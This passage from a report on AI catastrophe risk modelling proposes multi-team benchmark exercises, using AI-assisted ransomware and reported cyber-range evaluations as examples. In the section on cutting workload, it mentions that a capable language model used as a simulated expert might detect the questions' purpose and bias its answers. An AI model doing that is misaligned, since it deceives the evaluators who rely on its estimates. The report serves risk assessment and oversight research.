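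The similarity of the teams' totals is less encouraging because their reasons differed. The two ASEP teams disagreed about whether the main danger in one task was misunderstanding the situation or making a mistake while responding to it. Among the teams using another method, one divided the same task into two steps and another divided it into 14. Forester and colleagues call the similarity of the totals "somewhat serendipitous" and point out that the analyses would lead to different safety improvements.

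The teams agreed most closely on a task for which nobody could check the estimates. Eight of the nine teams gave estimates well within a factor of ten of each other, and two teams using the same method gave exactly the same mean. This task, one of five, would arise only if the reactor shut down automatically, but every crew shut it down by hand first, so nobody found out how often crews would have failed. On the task that proved hardest, which no crew completed in time, every method except ASEP seemed to give estimates that were too low.

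Part of the problem was timing. In one method, an estimated response time of 7 minutes gave a 1% chance of failing that task, while an estimate of 9 minutes made failure certain. Two competent teams could easily differ by two minutes. AI risk models may have similar thresholds, for instance if an attack succeeds only when the attacker finishes before a company's security staff notice it.

Other studies have had more favourable results. Boring and colleagues summarise one by Barry Kirwan, in which 30 assessors, ten using each of three methods, estimated error rates for 30 tasks. Nearly all the true rates came from records of plant operations or simulators. On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true rate. But the tasks were mostly about maintenance, and none required operators to work out a response from first principles. The assessors were also poor judges of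 their own accuracy.

A study by Bernhard Zimolong shows that an estimate can be close to the right total even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Forty-eight people ran a simulated factory under 12 combinations of motivation, workload and information. The overall error rate was 2.9%, and two methods came fairly close. One estimated 3.7%, and the other estimated 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on one setting. But the judges using one of these methods thought workload would matter most, when motivation and the amount of information mattered more. Judges who ranked the 12 combinations by difficulty also did poorly, and their ranking had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real one. The judges weren't experts in the methods, so this is weak evidence about how trained analysts would do, but it is still a good reason to check a model's parts as well as its total.

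### Which parts of an AI risk model could be checked

Nobody can check an estimate of AI catastrophe risk against a record of AI catastrophes. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial validation instead, in which researchers test one component of a risk model at a time. They mention trials that measure how much better novice hackers do at a challenge when they have unrestricted access to an AI model.

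The table shows what three kinds of evidence could test in a model of AI-assisted ransomware.

| Evidence | Risk factor it could test | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled trial with novices | How much AI raises the chance of completing one step | Number of attackers, number of attempts, loss per success |
| AI agent attacking a simulated network | Chance that the agent completes several steps in a row | Whether criminals would use it this way, and how real defenders would respond |
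| Recorded losses | Loss per attack, and perhaps the total | How much of the loss was due to AI |

In a hypothetical trial, 100 computing students each get an ordinary user account on a test network and try to gain administrator rights. The organisers give an AI assistant to 50 of them, chosen at random. If 5 of the 50 without it succeed and 15 of the 50 with it succeed, AI has tripled the success rate, with a 95% interval from about 1.2 to 7.6 times.

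This tests only one number in the risk model, the chance that attackers gain administrator rights once inside. It doesn't test how often attackers get inside, whether they can encrypt the files before anyone notices, whether AI draws more people into crime, or whether criminals would gain as much from AI as students do.

In the first ransomware example, AI multiplied both the number of criminal groups and the chance of gaining administrator rights by 1.5. A perfect trial with real criminals could confirm the increase in the chance of gaining administrator rights, but it would provide no evidence about the number of groups. Half of the uplift, measured on a log scale, would therefore still rest on judgement.

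Testing several steps together would also help. The UK's AI Security Institute uses simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, to evaluate how well AI systems can carry out attacks. If an AI agent completes full runs more often than the product of its success rates on the separate steps, a team that treated the steps as independent has underestimated the link between them. Jackson and colleagues expect such links to be common, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

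Recorded losses would test the whole model, at least for common crimes, but the records are poor. Workshop participants told Jackson and colleagues that estimates of damage vary a lot between sources. If one source put last year's ransomware losses at $1 billion and another at $3 billion, two teams whose models gave those figures could each cite a source that matched its result. Public lists of software vulnerabilities also typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, so even an accurate total wouldn't show how much AI had added to the losses.

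For an epidemic, a trial could measure whether novices complete a harmless laboratory task more often with AI. Teams would still have to judge how many people want to cause an epidemic and how many people it would kill. These are the factors that make the event a catastrophe, so a team could pass every available test and still be wrong by a factor of 100.

The trials would still be worth running if each team submits its prediction before seeing the results. As at Halden, the people who score the participants shouldn't see the predictions. A team that predicted a 1.1-fold improvement would need to explain its error if the trial found a threefold one, much like the experts who expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists. The organisers should also ask how each team would change its total if the result were high or low. If no result would change it, the trial is testing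 something the team doesn't think matters.

### What decision-makers can do while teams disagree

Some decisions don't depend on which team is right. In this invented example, Team B's total risk estimate is ten times Team A's, but both teams rank the safeguards in the same order, so the choice of which safeguard to prioritize is the same under either estimate.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
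| Expected yearly loss | $40 million | $400 million |
| Loss prevented by offline backups | $16 million | $160 million |
| Loss prevented by faster software updates | $10 million | $100 million |
| Loss prevented by email filters | $4 million | $40 million |

If the safeguards cost the same and a government can pay for only one, both teams would choose backups, because they disagree only about the number of attackers. Team B thinks there are ten times as many, which multiplies every row by ten and doesn't change the order of the rows.

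A disagreement about how attacks begin could change how a team ranks the safeguards. If Team B thought most attacks started with an email, it might expect filters to prevent $200 million in losses, and would rank them first. Organisers should therefore ask each team to rank the safeguards instead of inferring from the teams' totals whether their rankings would agree.

The order also doesn't show whether any safeguard is worth buying. If the backups cost $50 million a year, Team A would reject them because they prevent only $16 million of losses, while Team B would buy them. The teams decide differently because they disagree tenfold about the number of attackers.

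There is some evidence that teams can agree on a ranking even when their estimates differ widely. In the American study, all nine teams judged the same task the easiest, though their estimates for it differed by a factor of nearly 1,000. But a shared ranking can be wrong for the same reasons as a shared number. If the teams' shared model has no route through software suppliers, every team will agree that checking suppliers prevents nothing.

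A decision based on a threshold can also stay the same even when the teams' estimates vary widely. Suppose five teams put the yearly chance of a certain catastrophe at 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.08%, 0.2% and 0.5%, and a regulator won't allow a system to be released if the chance is above a fixed limit. If that limit is below 0.02%, the regulator would block the release whichever team's estimate it used.

| Regulator's limit | Teams above the limit | What the regulator can conclude |
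|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | Every estimate supports blocking the release |
| 0.1% | 2 | The decision depends on which team is right |
| 1% | 0 | Every estimate supports allowing it |

The highest estimate is 25 times the lowest in every row. Narrowing that spread could change the regulator's decision only if the limit is 0.1%. In that case, the regulator could spend money on narrowing it or decide which mistake would be worse.

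However, agreement between five teams is weaker evidence when their estimates are below a limit than when they are above it. If the models give lower bounds because they leave out routes to harm, correcting them can only raise the estimates. The omitted routes would only have to double the fifth team's estimate for it to reach the 1% limit. Jackson and colleagues say that a lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but that someone enforcing a threshold may need cautious assumptions and an upper bound.

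The regulator also has to decide which figure from each team to compare with the 1% limit. Suppose the fifth team's 0.5% is a median, with a 90% interval from 0.05% to 5%. If the team's uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, it thinks there is a 31% chance that the true risk is above 1%, and its mean is about 1.3%. All five medians are then below the limit, but the fifth team's mean is above it, so the regulator should choose the measure before seeing the estimates.

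### Two readings of a wide spread

A thousandfold spread between teams could mean that the analysis is worthless, or that nobody knows the answer and the teams have honestly shown this. The stages of the exercise give some evidence about which interpretation is right.

If the spread between estimates shrinks sharply when the organisers only clarify the wording, the teams were answering different questions. If two teams with the same method and evidence still differ greatly, the method probably leaves too much to the analyst's judgement, as SPAR-H did. Both results support the view that the analysis was poor, as does any difference that remains once the teams have identical values, but all of these problems are fixable.

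If the teams are honestly uncertain, they should still disagree after reading the same evidence, but be able to explain each other's reasons and trace the difference in their estimates to the same few risk factors. Their intervals for those factors should also be wide enough to overlap.

A spread that shrinks at the shared-model stage is harder to interpret. Some teams may have forgotten a route to harm, or considered it and thought it implausible. The organisers can find out which from the list of omitted routes that each team submitted with its own model. A team that wrote "we left out attacks through suppliers because few criminal groups have the patience" gave a reason that others can dispute, while a team that didn't mention suppliers probably overlooked them.

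The Halden results include both kinds of case. Half the crews failed to isolate the leaking generator in the hard version, so a team that estimated 2% had analyzed the task badly. For tasks that every crew completed, estimates hundreds of times apart could all fit the data, and the simulator results couldn't be used to tell which teams had been careful. Most of the important numbers in an AI catastrophe model are closer to the second case. If the teams' estimates of those numbers converge after a meeting, and nobody can point to new evidence or a corrected mistake, the original spread probably better reflected what the teams knew.

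## Whether an exercise could be run: people, secrecy, speed and sponsorship

Nobody can check most of the important numbers in an AI catastrophe model, so a benchmark exercise would depend on people who can make informed guesses about them. Such people are hard to recruit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware study, choosing people who had a track record in the field or had taken part in similar studies, and nine accepted.

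In each round, every expert had to answer 50 questions, covering ten risk factors at five levels of AI capability, with a total of 200 numbers and 50 written reasons. SaferAI says the two rounds take weeks or months.

Six teams of nine would need 54 experts, who would produce 5,400 estimates over two rounds. At SaferAI's acceptance rate of 21%, the organisers would have to send about 258 invitations. But that rate is very uncertain because it is based on 43 people. Its 95% interval runs from about 11% to 35%, so the organisers might need to send between 150 and 470 invitations. There may not be 470 suitable people in the world, and the later invitations would probably go to people who know less about the subject.

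Even 5,400 is too low for a proper shared-model stage, because the total rises to 6,480 if every expert also gives a baseline value for each of the ten factors. SaferAI also skipped the steps with a high baseline probability, which organisers can't do if they send out the model with its values blank.

Money is less of a problem. If each of the 5,400 estimates takes ten minutes, the 54 experts will spend 900 hours on the two rounds, or about 17 hours each. At $150 an hour, their fees come to $135,000, which a government or a large foundation could easily afford.

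### Cutting the workload

The table shows how much work the experts would do under several cheaper designs. All of them have six teams and two rounds.

| Design | Estimates per expert per round | Experts | Total estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate panels, ten factors, five capability levels | 50 | 54 | 5,400 |
| Separate panels, ten factors, two levels | 20 | 54 | 2,160 |
| Separate panels, four factors, two levels | 8 | 54 | 864 |
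| Two shared panels, ten factors, five levels | 50 | 18 | 1,800 |
| One shared panel, ten factors, five levels | 50 | 9 | 900 |

Asking about **fewer capability levels** would be the least harmful cut. SaferAI asked about five levels but reported its main results for only two, the best AI systems of October 2025 and a hypothetical system that solves the hardest benchmark tasks. With only two levels, however, the organisers would find it harder to spot an expert who ignores the AI's capability.

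**Fewer risk factors** would also mean fewer possible correlations to consider. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated. A model with four parameters has six such pairs. But if the organisers merge all the steps of an attack into one "chance of success", they can no longer see which step the teams disagree about. A sensible compromise would be to try a wide range of values for each factor before recruiting anyone, then merge or drop the factors that barely change the total.

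**Sharing experts** reduces recruitment the most, but it can hide disagreement. If all six teams had consulted only the more sceptical group in SaferAI's pilot, they would probably all have reported a small uplift. Two panels, each serving three teams, would give the organisers a chance to notice such disagreement. This would require 18 experts in total, and recruiting them would take about 86 invitations.

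This loss of independence matters in the first two stages but not in the third, shared-input stage, when the teams get the same evidence anyway. So the organisers could have the teams set their own values in the first two stages and bring in the panels' answers only at the third. That would remove most of the recruitment problem.

**Forecasters** could answer some of the questions in place of specialists. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that skilled generalists could compete with specialists on certain estimates, but doubted that they could do so on very technical ones. For example, a forecaster might do well at estimating how many criminal groups will be active in 2028, but badly at estimating how often an AI system can help one of them gain administrator rights.

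**LLM-simulated experts** cost very little, but have known problems with accuracy and independence. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the organisers would be using AI systems to estimate how dangerous AI systems are. A more capable model might detect the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust these estimates less than human ones, even when they are equally accurate. The organisers could still use language models to rehearse the exercise, testing the wording and finding which factors matter, and then pay people for the final estimates.

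### What the teams could see

Some teams would know far more than others. SaferAI writes that much of the data it wanted isn't public. It suggests that future models could draw on privileged records, such as those Google's security staff have used to study attempted misuse of AI. A team from such a company would have an advantage over a university team, and an organiser who didn't know about that advantage might attribute the difference in their estimates to their methods.

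Access to the AI systems is also uneven. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies when it announced the model in April 2026. Most outside teams could not have tried it. If the specification assumes that attackers can use a system without restrictions, the teams would ideally test a version with its safeguards switched off, but developers rarely give that to anyone except government institutes and a few contractors.

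Researchers have worked out ways to give outsiders more access. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describe "double-blind" testing, in which the evaluator can't see the model's internal parameters and the developer doesn't know exactly which tests the evaluator runs. They say such arrangements are possible but developers haven't put many into practice. For a first exercise, it would be simpler to give every team the same published test reports and have the testers answer written questions through the coordinators, as the ammonia plant's staff did in ASSURANCE.

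Ransomware teams could complete all three stages on public material. If a developer or government offered unpublished test results, the organisers could give them to the teams as a separate package at the end and record how much each team's estimate changed. A large change would show that outsiders' estimates depend heavily on what developers choose to publish. Epidemic teams could build their models from public sources if they kept to broad quantities, but only people with clearance could see the detailed evidence for the third stage.

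### Publishing results without helping attackers

Jackson and colleagues recommend tiered disclosure, in which the public would get the general findings and trusted technical bodies would also see the detailed scenarios and parameter values. Some workshop participants thought a model's structure is often more useful to share than its parameter values, because the values can be more sensitive and don't transfer as well to other situations.

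A benchmark exercise fits this scheme awkwardly, because its main result is a comparison of values. But the organisers can publish how much the teams' estimates differ without publishing the estimates themselves. Suppose three teams put the chance of completing a sensitive step at 2%, 4% and 10%. The organisers could multiply all three by the same secret constant and publish 1, 2 and 5. This preserves the ratios between the estimates and the variance of their logarithms. The organisers would have to check that readers couldn't work out the constant from other published figures, such as the totals.

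| Audience | What it could receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The specification, outline diagrams of the models, rescaled values for sensitive factors, and the teams' rankings of safeguards |
| The participating teams | All of that, plus each other's full models and reasons after each stage |
| A trusted technical body | All of that, plus sensitive attack details and unpublished test results |

Companies may worry more about liability than about secrecy. If a developer's own staff estimate that its product adds $50 million a year to ransomware losses, a victim's lawyer would want to use that estimate as evidence. Jackson and colleagues warn that without legal protection, people who find a risk before a remedy exists have strong reasons to keep quiet. They recommend safe-harbour rules to protect people who disclose such risks in good faith.

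Only legislators or regulators can create a safe harbour. The organisers of an exercise could keep the teams' names secret, but with six teams and perhaps three methods, insiders would easily guess who was who. They could also ask developers to supply evidence and correct factual errors instead of entering a team. A neutral body could collect that evidence, much like NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Jackson and colleagues say exists because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. The exercise would then lack the developers' own estimates, but it could go ahead without waiting for a change in the law.

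### How quickly the estimates would age

SaferAI set its "current" level of AI capability using scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. By February 2026, about four months later, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 100% in the company's own tests on 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity chapter in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists that score for both models.

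Progress on BountyBench is harder to follow. A public database entry, Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench*, covers ten AI agents but has results for only 28% of the possible agent-task pairs. As of 6 December 2026, no scores for the year's leading models seem to be public, so it isn't possible to say how far SaferAI's second measure has moved.

Tests on simulated networks have become outdated almost as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI then worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke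 into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cyber test in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). If the runs were independent, its true success rate is at least 78% with 95% confidence. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that criminals could do the same to a real company. But experts had spent five months building the test (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*), and AISI had expected it to last "for a lot longer" (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*).

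The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI also tracks how long a cybersecurity task AI systems can complete. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend. Even at 4.7 months per doubling, AI systems at the end of a year-long exercise would be able to complete tasks almost six times as long as at the start.

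So the results of a year-long exercise on the risk from "current AI" would be out of date by the time they were published, and an exercise that took four years, as DIGMAP did, would be far too slow.

### Whether conditional estimates solve this

SaferAI's estimates are still useful because they are conditional on what the attackers' AI can do. When a new system comes out, readers can look up the estimate for the hardest benchmark task it solves, without reconvening the experts.

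The method stops working when AI systems reach the top of the benchmark's scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra would probably get the same estimate for any factor tied to Cybench, although AISI's results indicate that they would not be equally helpful to an attacker. Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar problem in early comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5. Scores on many of the benchmarks were so close to the maximum that they hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing working attacks.

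Different tests also give different impressions of the same improvement. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the success rate on its easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on its medium ones from 15% to 30%. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. Depending on which challenges it relied on, a team might conclude that a great deal had changed or might not update at all.

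Another weakness, which SaferAI acknowledges, is that AI systems don't always solve tasks in the order of difficulty its analysts assumed. If a system solves the fifth task but fails the third, the lookup gives no clear result.

One alternative is to describe the capability in words. OpenAI calls a model's cyber capability "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. This definition will stay useful longer than a benchmark, but two teams could easily disagree about how many systems count as "many" and what makes one "hardened".

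The organisers could combine the two approaches by basing levels on AISI's networks and adding one that no AI system has reached. Level 1 would be a system that reliably completes The Last Ones, level 2 one that reliably completes Zero Energy, and level 3 one that could do the same against a network with active defenders. Teams could consult published results for the first two levels but would have to rely on their own judgement for the third.

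Other parts of the estimate would still go out of date. SaferAI says that ransom payments and victims' costs can fluctuate wildly from year to year, and defenders will have better AI too. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants generally preferred to update risk models after important events, such as the release of a much more capable AI system or the discovery of a new kind of attack, and not just on fixed dates. The organisers of an exercise could freeze the specification at the start, keep a list of such events, and finish with a short round in which each team says how the listed events would change its estimate.

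The delay may matter less than it seems. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and the gap has narrowed since. An exercise that assumes unrestricted access to a leading AI system may therefore finish about when criminals can download an equivalent one. AISI cautions that this pattern may not continue for the largest recent jumps in capability.

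The reasons teams disagree probably last longer than their estimates. If two teams differ mainly because one thinks there are five times as many ransomware groups as the other does, a new AI model won't settle their disagreement.

### Who has a reason to take part

Developers already have legal reasons to estimate these risks, but not to do so in a multi-team exercise. Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories that provide the most advanced models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define those methods and that experts don't agree on them. They say California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish the assessments, but also leaves most details of the method open. A company could presumably satisfy both with one risk model that its own staff built.

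An exercise could help define "state of the art". If two teams used the same popular method and got results that differed by a factor of a hundred, a regulator would have good reason to stop accepting a single team's result from that method. If their results were similar and they could explain the remaining gap, a company using the method could defend its assessment more easily. A company that expects its own method to do badly has an equally clear reason not to take part.

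Touzet and colleagues outline an arrangement in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. The regulator would want to know how much a second competent team's estimate might differ from the developer's. If such estimates typically differ by a factor of ten, a developer's estimate of half the limit is only weak evidence that the risk is below the limit.

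This makes public bodies the most natural sponsors. The European Commission published the Code, and its JRC has run exercises like this before. AISI has test results that most teams could not produce themselves. Neither sells AI systems, though both answer to governments that may want AI companies to invest in their countries.

Insurers are less certain prospects. Jackson and colleagues mention them only as an example of organisations that combine technical expertise with standardised evaluation. Companies that sell cyber insurance would presumably like better estimates of ransomware losses, and their claims records could improve the baseline. They would have much less use for an estimate of the chance that a tenth of humanity dies, since no insurer could pay the resulting claims.

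Casper and Mindermann's report offers general support for a benchmark exercise. It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from several leading AI developers, and says that competing companies and governments may have an interest in working out carefully defined risk thresholds together. It lists risk modelling among its research topics and says that AI risk assessors don't yet widely use the structured techniques common in fields like nuclear safety. Its section on risk analysis doesn't propose having several teams model the same threat, so a sponsor couldn't cite it as endorsing a benchmark exercise.

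### Who should write the specification

Whoever writes the specification can influence the result without changing any team's estimate. A developer might want it to assume that all safeguards work, and a group campaigning for stricter rules might want it to assume that none do. The organisers could ask for estimates under both assumptions, but doing this for every disputed choice would multiply the work.

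Jackson and colleagues argue that the same organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. By the same logic, nobody who enters a team should write the specification or analyse the results. SaferAI, for instance, could organise an exercise or take part in one, but shouldn't do both.

That will be hard to arrange in such a small field. Jackson's co-authors include people who developed the scenario method, the Bayesian network and the banded method, as well as Lohn, who wrote the analysis of disagreement about existential risk. They don't agree about everything, but they have discussed these problems together and may share some blind spots. At least one or two teams should come from outside AI safety, perhaps from nuclear engineering or insurance.

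A committee of three or four people could write the specification. It would include a nuclear analyst who has run a similar exercise, a specialist in the threat, and someone from the public body that will use the results. Developers could comment on factual errors, and the committee should publish those comments.

### Strategic estimates

Some participants will have an interest in a low or a high estimate. Jackson and colleagues discuss the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a possible template for AI because it draws on many independently developed models. They note that its need for consensus has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer conservative estimates, and they expect AI developers to have similar incentives. Pressure could also go the other way, for example from a research group whose funding depends on the risk looking serious.

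An exercise is partly protected against this because it doesn't need a consensus, and the organisers can publish every team's result. But a strategic team could still do harm. In an invented example, six teams estimate yearly losses at $50 million, $80 million, $100 million, $100 million, $200 million and $400 million. One of the teams at $100 million then reports $1 million instead.

| | Honest estimates | One strategic estimate |
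|---|---|---|
| Median | $100 million | $90 million |
| Variance of the logarithms | 0.10 | 0.84 |

The median hardly changes, but the variance rises about eightfold. A company that wanted to discredit risk estimates in general could enter one extreme estimate and then point out that the experts can't agree, without having to shift the median.

The organisers can limit this by showing how the spread changes when they leave out each team in turn, and by requiring a reason for every value. A strategic team would then have to defend, for instance, the claim that there are a hundredth as many attackers as everyone else thinks to people who study attackers. Flat fees would also help, as would randomly assigning which team reviews which model.

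Rewards for accuracy are less useful. The organisers could score the teams on questions that will soon have answers, such as how the next AI system performs on one of AISI's networks, but a strategic team could answer those honestly and distort only the numbers that nobody can check.

### A possible pilot

The following pilot is a sketch made for this report, and no research group has proposed it in this form. It would cover AI-assisted ransomware against firms with fewer than 250 staff, because the main aim is to test whether the procedures work.

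The exercise would have six teams of three analysts. Two teams would use the scenario method, two would use Bayesian networks and two would judge the total directly. Each team would estimate the yearly loss in 2028 without AI and at the three capability levels based on AISI's networks.

| Month | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The committee drafts the specification. Language models look for ambiguities, and each team writes down how it reads the text. |
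| 2–3 | Own-model stage. Each team records a direct estimate of the total, then builds its model from public sources and lists the routes to harm it left out. |
| 4 | Shared-model stage. Every team fills in a blank model with six risk factors, without talking to the others. |
| 5–6 | Shared-input stage. The teams receive the answers of two expert panels, revise their values, and finally run the model with identical values. |
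| 7 | Each team says how any new AI system or attack would change its estimate. The organisers analyse the results. |
| 8 | Publication |

The six risk factors would be those of the first ransomware example: attackers, attempts, three steps of the attack and the loss per success. Two panels of six experts each would answer their questions during months 3 to 5. In the first half of the shared-input stage, one team from each method would see the first panel's answers and the other three teams would see the second panel's. All six teams would then see both. If the panels disagreed as much as the groups in SaferAI's pilot did, the organisers could see how much the disagreement affected the teams.

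Recruiting twelve experts would take about 57 invitations at SaferAI's acceptance rate. Each expert would estimate six factors at a baseline and at three capability levels, giving 24 estimates per round. Over two rounds, the twelve would give 576 estimates, about a tenth of the 5,400 in the full design.

The teams would do most of the work. If each analyst spends 20 days, each expert two days and each of two organisers 160 days, the exercise would take about 700 days of work and, at $800 a day, cost roughly $560,000. These figures are all guesses, and the teams using Bayesian networks would probably need more time because they would be adapting a method that exists only as an illustration.

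The organisers should publish every team's total at every stage, the outline of its model, its ranking of three or four safeguards and a log of its changes. They should also run each team's inputs through the other teams' models wherever the models are compatible. With only six teams, the case for a second round shouldn't depend on what percentage of the disagreement comes from the choice of model.

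The organisers should decide in advance what the first round must achieve to justify a second. At least five of the six teams should finish within ten months. When the teams use identical values in the shared model, their totals should match to within about 5%, which allows for random variation in their simulations. For most pairs of teams, the organisers should be able to name the definition, route or risk factor behind the largest part of the gap between the two original estimates, and both teams should accept the explanation. At least one team should also have discovered something it had missed, such as losses from stolen data.

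If the pilot met these conditions, the second round could cover a human-caused epidemic, with some new teams. If the teams still read the specification differently after month 1, the organisers should fix that first, because the problem would be worse with a less familiar threat. A wide spread of estimates at the end of the pilot wouldn't be a reason to stop, as long as the teams could explain what they disagreed about.
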